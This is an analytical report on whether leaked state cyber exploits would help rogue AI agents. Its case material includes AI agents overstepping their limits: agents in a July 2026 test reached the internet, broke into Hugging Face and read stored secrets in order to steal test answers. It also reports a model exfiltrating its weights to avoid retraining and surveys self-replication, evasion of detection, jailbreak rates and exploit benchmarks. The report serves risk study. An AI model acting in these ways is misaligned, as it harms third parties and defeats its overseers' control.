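Any person or AI agent that had downloaded EternalBlue could have attacked the machines that still lacked the patch in late 2018. The fourth premise of the accelerant claim is that a rogue agent would obtain and use such exploits. To do so, it would have to be running where no human could stop it and have a way to get exploits that a state had hidden or lost. AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems without anyone telling them to, but no agent is known to have permanently escaped human control or obtained a state's exploits.

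### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

Some security researchers use the term *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent* (HACCA) for a future AI system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It would be as capable as a sophisticated criminal group, or possibly an intelligence agency.

To keep going by itself, such an agent would need to be good at much more than hacking. It would have to run its own computers, coordinate its copies, obtain processing power and money, avoid detection, and adapt when defenders responded. An agent working for a criminal gang can leave some of these jobs to the gang, but a rogue agent would have to do them all.

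The researchers expect states and criminals to want HACCAs as tools, and consider self-sustaining rogue HACCAs a more speculative danger. They think loss of control is unlikely with early versions, because these would have to support themselves and stick to their own goals while many people tried to shut them down. They also warn that the change to self-sustaining systems may be hard to see coming.

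They guess that HACCAs will become feasible between 2028 and 2030, which they call a naive extrapolation from trends in which AI's relevant abilities doubled every seven or eight months. HACCAs may become feasible sooner. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, cite a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of tasks that agents can complete. At that pace, the same progress would take about half as long, and HACCAs would become feasible in 2027 or 2028.

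A weaker kind of escape looked possible by early 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected the situation to get worse within months.

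### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running the models reached the internet anyway. Without any human telling them to, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

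Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools. They also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

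Some of the flaws the agents used were zero-days they had found themselves. Nothing in the public record suggests that any exploit came from a government.

The agents were looking for answers to their test. It had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck began searching other people's systems for solutions, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from those 198. The incident is a small version of what premise 4 describes, because agents that could not solve an exploit problem tried to steal the answer from somebody who might have it. They gained nothing by it, and most already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted, but they had read a public description of a stricter grading program.

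In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to calling the agent rogue. He said it had been given a task and had cheated. He said this in July, a month before OpenAI published extracts from the agents' reasoning. The extracts partly support him, since the goal did come from the test. But one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group.

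These agents still don't meet this report's definition of a rogue agent, because OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. They got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a breach. Staff linked the alert to the breach the next day. They had found suspicious agent activity after an earlier alert on 27 June, but decided not to stop the tests.

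Uuk and colleagues describe a scale that rates a loss of control by how much harm it does and how hard it is to end. *Deviation* is low on both, *bounded* loss of control does severe harm but people can end it, and *strict* loss of control is severe and persistent. The July incident was at most a bounded loss of control.

There is no public sign that the agents copied their models to outside machines, or that any of them kept running after OpenAI ended the tests. OpenAI says it quarantined the main model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers only events from 26 June to 13 July. During the following week, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the only public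 account of that period is the company's own.

Other companies then looked for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the cause was different. A misunderstanding with a partner had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models, which had been told that everything was simulated, treated real systems as part of the exercise. The incidents are evidence that the models can break into real organisations, but weak evidence that they would do so against instructions. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

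### Can an agent copy itself?

The July agents acted across many machines but, as far as anyone knows, did not copy themselves. To replicate, an agent has to break into another machine, install its weights and supporting software there, and start the copy. Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm did this on a closed network. Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested several models on the same task, with one prompt and no further human help.

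| Model | Produced a working copy, excluding refusals | Counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because their makers keep their weights private. Qwen is a Chinese family of models that anyone can download. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break into a machine and set up another model there. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself, and in one run it moved from machine to machine across three continents, making three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was ready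 to continue.

These were easy targets. Each had a single planted flaw and no security software, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Even so, Qwen3.6-27B failed two times out of three. At that rate, each copy would have to attack more than three such machines for the number of copies to grow, and real machines would be harder to break into.

The newest published evaluation, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), looked at cheap household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps for replication but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. Larger models, starting with the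 openly available GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and small self-copying agents may be possible soon afterwards.

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems because ordinary worms already copy themselves. Zhou and Freeman add that an AI replicator could work out how to run on devices it had not encountered before.

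All these tests measure whether a model can replicate when someone asks it to. The evidence on whether a model would try unasked is mixed. Air and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though models' scores on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers provoked attempts by training Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, it then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

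Somebody could release a rogue agent with instructions to spread, so it wouldn't need to start replicating on its own. That person could use a model that is free to download, and its safety training would offer little protection because anyone with the weights can remove it.

Uuk and colleagues rated autonomous replication "speculative". That rating looks out of date on whether agents can replicate themselves, but it is still about right on whether they would do so unprompted in the real world.

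### Computing power, money and detection

At present, a rogue agent is probably limited most by its need for machines that can run its model. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade tests takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre graphics processors, while the smaller ones need a single processor. Few internet-facing servers have suitable hardware, and Air and colleagues think a replicating agent's main obstacle is likely to be finding ones that it can also break into. A rogue copy of a leading company's best model would need more hardware, and its weights would first have to be copied out of the company.

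An agent could rent computers instead of stealing them, but a single processor for the smaller Qwen models costs \$1 to \$2 an hour, so a thousand copies would cost \$24,000 to \$48,000 a day. The agent would have to earn or steal that money and keep finding providers willing to take its payments. Using household devices would avoid the expense, but only the least capable models fit on them, and Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days.

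Whether a slow replicator lasts depends on how quickly people remove it. Suppose the number of copies would double every $d$ days if nobody interfered, and that owners remove half of any group of copies within $h$ days. If $h$ is larger than $d$, the number of copies doubles every

$$\frac{1}{1/d-1/h}$$

days. If $h$ is smaller, the copies die out.

Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to notice an intrusion. If owners removed copies as soon as they noticed them, an agent that would otherwise double every three days would double about every 4.3 days, and would go from one copy to 10,000 in about two months. If owners removed half the copies within two days, the agent would disappear. This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes an unlimited supply of suitable devices. Hardly anyone monitors a television box, so household devices are a better refuge than their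 processing power suggests.

On servers, the Palisade agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, far less time than most companies take to react. The agents left obvious traces that security staff could look for, such as very large file transfers and heavy processor use, although such activity is normal at companies that work with AI.

Uuk and colleagues point out that people might never detect the most severe cases of loss of control. An agent hiding on a few machines could be missing from the public record, but it is much less likely that one has spread to thousands of machines, each running an AI model, without a security company noticing.

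### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND researchers have studied how the US government might respond if an agent did spread that far. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with different players. In the exercise, 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, play the senior officials who advise the president in a national security crisis.

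The exercise has two turns. In the first, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody can say who is responsible. In the second, set about a week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have no known motive. In each turn, the players recommend what the president should do.

They wanted to know above all who had launched the attack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Many thought current capabilities would be inadequate, and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an agent that had already spread so widely. They asked for faster ways to analyse hostile AI systems, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan, written before the crisis, for finding and shutting down infected machines.

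A game like this can reveal what officials would need to know and which plans they lack. It can't show how likely the crisis is, because the designers decided in advance that the agents had escaped and spread. Smith and colleagues don't claim that it can, and they plan to compare more runs before judging which policies would be best.

The players' difficulty with attribution suggests a harm that the accelerant claim leaves out. A leaked exploit could make a crisis more dangerous even if it did not help the rogue agent spread, because the agent could be mistaken for the hackers of the state that stockpiled the exploit, or for a rival known to have copied the same tools. Researchers made the reverse mistake with APT31 when they thought an American exploit the group used was Chinese.

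### First route: a public leak

If a rogue agent existed, the easiest way for it to get a state's exploits would be to download them after a leak, because a person would already have got them past the intelligence agency's security. This would also take little initiative. When the July agents were stuck, they searched the internet for ready-made solutions, and looking for published attack code is much the same behaviour.

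The main objection is that an agent that began looking a year after a leak would find fewer vulnerable machines, particularly if a criminal worm had already frightened owners into installing the patch. Leaks of exploits good enough for a worm are also rare. But a small agent that could not write its own exploits might still use leaked ones to break into a fair number of neglected machines.

An agent could also try to buy exploits from a broker. Peter Williams dealt with his broker under a false name, so an agent might be able to do the same. Prices run to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so the agent would first have to get the money.

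### Second route: an AI system inside the agency

Williams, Schulte and Martin all had legitimate access to the secrets they took. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models working for governments now pose the same kind of risk. It defines an insider as anyone with authorised access whose actions can damage national security, whether or not they mean to. A model could deliberately pass secrets to outsiders or put them in the wrong place by mistake. Existing rules on insider threats mostly refer to people, so they may not cover models.

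Pistillo and colleagues show that AI's access to military systems is growing quickly. The Department of War has put AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. Personnel can also create agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

Less is public about the NSA. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports from 2026 that the agency uses limited-release models, including Anthropic's Mythos, mainly to scan for exploitable flaws. It is unclear from the reports whether the agency is checking its own side's systems or looking for ways into other people's. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, but the deputy director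 did not say which companies take part.

None of this shows that a model can reach the NSA's stored exploits. But if the NSA uses AI to find flaws for its stockpile, the model will have information about the flaws it finds, even without access to the stored exploits. The testing programme is also a reason for care, since the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed happened while they were testing models with reduced safeguards. It is not publicly known whether the NSA runs similar tests, or how well any such tests are separated from its secret files.

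Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model that misbehaves in artificial tests will not necessarily do so in real use. The July incident makes that caveat less reassuring, because nobody had set up the test to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face. Their claim that AI insiders are "functionally indistinguishable" from human ones is harder to accept. Williams carried code out of an isolated network on a portable drive, whereas a model would need a person to carry the exploits out or a connection that should not exist. An agency can also record everything a model does and test it thousands of times before giving it any access, neither of which is possible with an employee. But an agency may use the same model in many offices, and a fault in it would be present in all of them.

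Even after stealing the exploits, the model would have to send them to an agent already outside human control, or get its own weights out as well, for a rogue agent to have them. If it posted them online, or left them on an exposed server by accident, the result would be another public leak.

### Third route: a state's own agent

A state could also deliberately give exploits to an agent and then lose control of it. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think states have strong reasons to build agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks autonomously. States could use such agents to pressure rivals by threatening to wreck their power or water supply. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates if an enemy destroys its government or cuts the country off from the internet. This would appeal to smaller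 states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar argue that these incentives will push states to use the agents before testing them properly.

They also argue that losing control of software is worse than losing control of a physical weapon, because a runaway drone soon needs fuel and ammunition, whereas an agent can copy itself and keep running. The comparison slightly understates an agent's needs, since it must have processors to run on, and a capable agent needs many. An army or intelligence service could supply those at the start, however, and most rogue agents couldn't count on that.

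Dubber and Lazar accept that there is no public evidence of a fully autonomous military agent in use. They identify the weakest link as autonomous decision-making, which means choosing what to do once inside a network. The closest public case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group probably working for the Chinese state. AI agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets, and people directed the rest.

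A state has good reason to keep its best exploits away from such an agent. If the agent carried a whole collection, a target that captured it could copy everything. The operators could send it one exploit at a time, so that an escaped agent would have only what it had already received. They could also build in a shutdown mechanism, but that is poorly suited to a dead hand, which has to keep working when its owners are gone and the enemy is trying to disable it.

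A larger problem for the accelerant claim is that the agent Dubber and Lazar imagine might not need a stockpile, because it looks for weaknesses and writes attack code itself. Its escape could be a disaster, but the state's secret exploits would have contributed little to it.

### Which route needs the fewest assumptions

There is no public example of an agent obtaining a state's exploits by any of these routes, and more would still have to happen for some routes to succeed than for others.

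| Route | What has already happened | What would still have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Public leak | Exploits suited to worms leaked in 2017, and agents have searched the internet for ready-made solutions | An agent escapes control and finds leaked exploits while enough machines remain unpatched |
| AI inside the agency | Governments have put AI models on classified networks | A model gets access to exploits, takes or spills them, and gets them off an isolated network to an agent outside control |
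| State's own agent | A state-backed group has used AI agents for spying | A state gives stockpiled exploits to an autonomous agent, loses control of it, and cannot shut it down |

All three routes need an agent that can survive without its operators, which is the least certain step. A public leak needs the fewest other assumptions. The hard part is leaking the stockpile, which people have already done once and could do again without help from AI.

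The 2017 leak gives a very rough rate of 7% a year for new leaks of that kind. For the insider route to be equally likely, its three additional steps (access, theft or spillage, and getting the exploits out) would each need a probability of about 41%, since $0.41^3 \approx 0.07$. That seems high for an agency that takes ordinary precautions, although it will become more plausible if agencies let AI agents handle exploits routinely.

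The route that needs the fewest assumptions would give the agent an advantage for the shortest time. An escaped military agent, by contrast, could have exploits that no software maker knows about, and some might keep working for years.

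## Whether a leak would matter to agents that find their own flaws

Exploits that keep working for years help a rogue agent only if it could not soon find equally good ones itself. The accelerant claim depends most on this condition (premise 5), which seemed fairly safe to assume in 2025 but seems much less so now.

### The substitution objection

The *substitution objection* is that a leaked stockpile would help only agents that were already dangerous without it. An agent able to do worldwide damage would have to be a very good hacker, so it could find its own exploits if it didn't have the state's.

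The objection applies most strongly to the most capable agents. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* sets a minimum standard for a HACCA, a highly autonomous agent that some researchers expect: it must be able to run operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least \$1 million. It would be odd if an agent could do all that work but could not find a flaw. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were well short of that standard, yet they used zero-days they had found themselves.

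An agent might not need zero-days. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, writes that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw about three hours after its disclosure, while organisations take an average of 243 days to patch. For flaws that CISA lists as already under attack, the policy group Aspen Digital gives a median of 43 days to patch. By either figure, an agent that can turn public advisories into exploits has weeks or months to use each one. New advisories also appear every day, while a leaked stockpile ages and gains no new exploits.

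### How well models write exploits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits 181 times when tested on flaws that Mozilla had already patched in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's earlier model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

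A month later, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two harder tests led by university researchers. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. ExploitGym, the test that the July agents were trying to cheat on, has 898 known flaws in widely used software. Models had two hours for each ExploitGym task, with some standard defences switched off.

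| Test | Newer model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws | Mythos Preview: 181 exploits | Opus 4.6: 2 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Mythos Preview: 21 | Every other model on the standard setup: 0 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Mythos Preview: 157 | Opus 4.6: 15 |

The ExploitGym score is better than it looks, because many of the flaws cannot give an attacker control. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that about 584 can, which would make the success rate 27%. Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

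OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it scored 100% on ExploitBench. In case Astra had seen the benchmark's flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on these and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to OpenAI's figures reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The 100% is therefore a poor guide to how Astra performs on new flaws, but Astra still did much better on them than Sol. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

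All these tests start from a known flaw. The security company Irregular set a more realistic task, giving models current software and hardware with no planted flaws and no suggested way in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges Irregular labelled Easy, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, so the labels were not very accurate. It solved none of the seven in the top tier and failed against fully hardened targets.

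OpenAI does report successes against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two companies tested different systems, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so both accounts can be right. Live defenders would make attacks harder. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks without defenders or security tools, and warned that it could not tell from the results whether the model would breach a well-defended system.

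None of the published exploits is clearly an elite exploit, the kind a fast worm needs. Astra's browser attack worked only when the browser opened a file. Its operating-system attack, which took less than 12 hours according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, works only for someone already on the machine. Astra also broke into a widely used database over the network, but gained only the database program's privileges. Mythos Preview came closest, taking full control of a file server running the FreeBSD operating system over the network and without a password, although such servers probably number well under ten million. Both companies withhold details of unpatched flaws, so they may have stronger exploits they have not described.

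### Finding flaws, and finding real ones

The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Security contractors paid by Anthropic checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, but the maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program installed on billions of devices, had a less favorable view of the model.

In May, a Mythos scan of the program curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent them 45 more. They confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

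Curl is among the hardest programs to find flaws in. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, so the easy flaws were gone. By November the project had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks all modern AI models are good at finding flaws and that Mythos is at most a little better.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations published in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had just offered its partners up to \$100 million in free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

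If even older models can find flaws, the ability to write exploits separates strong agents from weak ones. False alarms would also be less of a problem for an agent than for curl's maintainers, who have to read every report. An agent can test each suspected flaw on its own copy of the program and drop the ones that don't work.

### What a ready-made exploit saves

A leaked exploit is tested and ready to use. By the RAND study's figures, this saves human developers weeks of searching and weeks more of development.

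AI has shortened the development stage. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took half a day and cost less than \$1,000.

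Searching for a new flaw is less predictable. The most serious flaw found in a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, could crash a machine but not take it over. The runs cost just under \$20,000. That is a small sum for a government, but an agent running on a few stolen processors might not have the computing power for many such searches. Nobody has published how much work it takes a model to find a flaw and build an elite exploit, so a leaked one could save an agent a few days or many months.

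Reliability is the other advantage. An attacker may get only one try at a target, and Cheng and colleagues note that stability is often critical in traded exploits. The NSA had years to make EternalBlue stable before it leaked. But this advantage is shrinking too. For one browser flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time, Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

The time a leak saves an agent matters only if defenders would have used that time. An agent that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week. If nobody was going to notice it that week, a leak would make the damage happen sooner but wouldn't add much to it.

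### Closed products

Anyone can read Linux's source code, but most commercial products are closed-source, and a state may hold exploits for products that are hard to study from outside. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both use open-source software, so they may overstate how well models would do against closed products.

More direct evidence suggests that hiding source code does little to prevent agents from finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, and it then found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. On a test of analysing programs without their source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures that noze reproduces. Human experts also seem to manage without source code, since the RAND study found no sign that exploits for closed-source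 products lasted longer than those for open-source ones.

Getting hold of the product may be a bigger problem for an agent. A state can buy an expensive industrial controller and take it apart, but an agent that exists only as software cannot. A leaked exploit might then be its only way to attack that equipment. This is conjecture. Such equipment is also too rare to help a worm spread much, though an attack on it could cause serious damage in one place.

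### Agents built on open-weight models

A leak would help weaker agents more than strong ones. The weaker agents would most likely be built on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. A rogue agent could obtain such a model without stealing it, and the maker could not switch it off.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has consistently found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks. By mid-2026 the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. It is wider on long operations than on narrow tasks. Import AI (2026) quotes AISI's finding that on a simulated attack against a whole network, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. A leaked exploit would not close that gap, because it would help a model break in but not plan what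 to do afterwards.

Open-weight models are improving quickly. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, significantly below the leading models. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it could solve some long tasks in a test on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

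Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to show that ability. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

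Open-weight models can now be strong, so the agents with most to gain from a leak are those whose models are small enough to run on a single processor or a household device. There is little evidence about small models. According to Epoch AI, the security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos. But recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it in a large program or writing an exploit for it. No one seems to have published an experiment measuring how much further a small model spreads when given a ready-made elite exploit, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

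### Many users at once

A public leak would give the same exploit to every agent, criminal gang and government that wanted it. The 2017 attacks are good evidence that people would use it, but there is no comparable evidence for AI agents.

The accelerant claim does not cover harm done by people, however, and other attackers might even leave the agent fewer machines to compromise. Each destructive worm would frighten some owners into patching, and some of the remaining machines would be out of action by the time the agent arrived. The harm done by these additional attackers is a better argument for disclosing flaws than for the accelerant claim.

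A capable open-weight model can now spread the way a leaked exploit does, because it is just as easy to copy. Its users can also keep making new exploits with it.

### A weak, a middling and a frontier agent

The counterfactual share is the part of an agent's harm that would not have happened without the stockpile. It depends on whether the agent could use a leaked exploit and whether it would have made an equally good one in time anyway.

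A leaked exploit would usually change nothing for a weak agent, such as one running a small model on television boxes. Such an agent can try common passwords and old flaws, but it makes mistakes in long tasks. It would probably fail to adapt the exploit to the machines it found or to manage the resulting copies.

A middling agent might run a good open-weight model on stolen servers. It programs well, can adapt someone else's exploit to its own operation, and can write exploits for some known flaws. It cannot reliably produce an elite exploit, but a leak would give it one.

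A frontier agent, one at least as good as the best models of late 2026, could easily use the leaked exploit. It could probably also find another way into most of the same machines, but the leak would save it some time and money.

The share may therefore be largest for agents of intermediate ability, because weak agents can't use the exploits and strong ones don't need them. This is an argument rather than a finding, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose any agent can do \$1 billion of damage through common weaknesses, or \$10 billion with an elite exploit it can use.

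| Agent | Chance it could use a leaked exploit | Chance it would make its own in time | Expected damage with the leak | Expected damage without | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 0% | \$1.45 billion | \$1 billion | 31% |
| Middling | 60% | 10% | \$6.4 billion | \$1.9 billion | 70% |
| Frontier | 95% | 90% | \$9.55 billion | \$9.1 billion | 5% |

The ranking of the shares could easily change. If the weak agent could do only \$100 million of damage through common weaknesses, its share would rise to 83%, higher than the middling agent's. The amount of damage the leak adds is a more stable measure, since it would still be about nine times as large for the middling agent as for the weak one.

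An agent that survives without its operators is more likely to be middling than to match the strongest models, because those models are hard to obtain and to run on stolen machines.

However, what counts as middling changes fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. If writing an elite exploit takes four times as long as the longest task an agent can complete, models doubling every 4.7 months would close the gap in about nine months. An escaped agent would not improve by waiting, but it could download a newer open-weight model if it had the hardware to run it. A leak would matter most to such an agent in the months before that model came out.

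AI models' improvement at finding software flaws does not appear to be slowing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported that it was even better at finding them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### If widespread worms return

The share also depends on how many other flaws are available, and Healey expects that number to rise sharply. He thinks AI may return cybersecurity to the early 2000s, when a new worm took down large parts of the internet every few months because nearly all computers had the same flaws. In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Healey cites an estimate by Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the list of costly cyberattacks, that worms caused more than \$250 billion of damage (in 2025 dollars) between 1999 and 2004.

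That era ended partly because Microsoft made its software much more secure and companies built better defences. Healey fears that tens of thousands of flaws found with AI will overwhelm the people who have to patch them. He expects AI-driven defences to protect mainly rich organisations and the customers of big technology companies, leaving out many home routers, medical devices and industrial systems.

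Healey's article does not discuss state stockpiles, but if he is right, they would probably be a smaller part of the danger. A forecast quoted in *Policy Pulse* (2026) puts the number of flaws publicly catalogued in 2026 at about 66,000, while Healey estimated that the American stockpile held 50 or 60 at most. The difference in useful flaws is smaller, because agencies keep the ones that are useful to them and very few of the 66,000 could carry a worm. Even so, an agent that already had many ways into a machine would gain little from another.

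Healey also expects the worst to pass once AI has helped defenders find and fix the accumulated flaws in old software. State stockpiles could then matter more again. If AI helped fix the common flaws but missed a few that a government had kept secret, a leak might give an agent its only way into a well-maintained machine.

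## New collections of unpatched flaws

Someone has to keep a record of each flaw found with AI until the product's maker writes a patch. By late 2026, AI companies, software makers and governments were keeping many thousands of these records, so intelligence agencies are no longer the only owners of large collections of unpatched flaws. Some of the new collections exist because of schemes meant to get flaws disclosed.

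### Stockpiles and backlogs

A state wants the flaws in its stockpile to stay unpatched so that it can use them in attacks. A *backlog* is a collection of flaws waiting for repair, and its owner wants them fixed. Flaws in a backlog should therefore last much less than five years, the median lifespan of an exploit in the RAND study. A backlog also contains fewer finished exploits than a stockpile. A typical entry describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, sometimes with a small program that proves the flaw is real.

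A collection of unpatched flaws is useful to a thief even if its owner only meant to fix them. In September 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that an attacker had broken into the restricted part of its bug tracker and seen 185 private entries, 53 of them severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla believed the attacker had used one of them against Firefox users. Former Microsoft employees told Reuters in 2017 that hackers had broken into the company's database of unfixed flaws in 2013. Microsoft found no evidence that the hackers had used the information, but some of the former employees thought the company had too little data to be sure.

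AI has made this kind of theft more worthwhile. A thief used to need a skilled developer to turn a bug report into an exploit, but the strongest AI models can now often do that work.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June. Anthropic also runs its own scans of open-source software.

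Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, while Anthropic's own scanning found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high severity. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic said it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because its survey covered only some of the partners.

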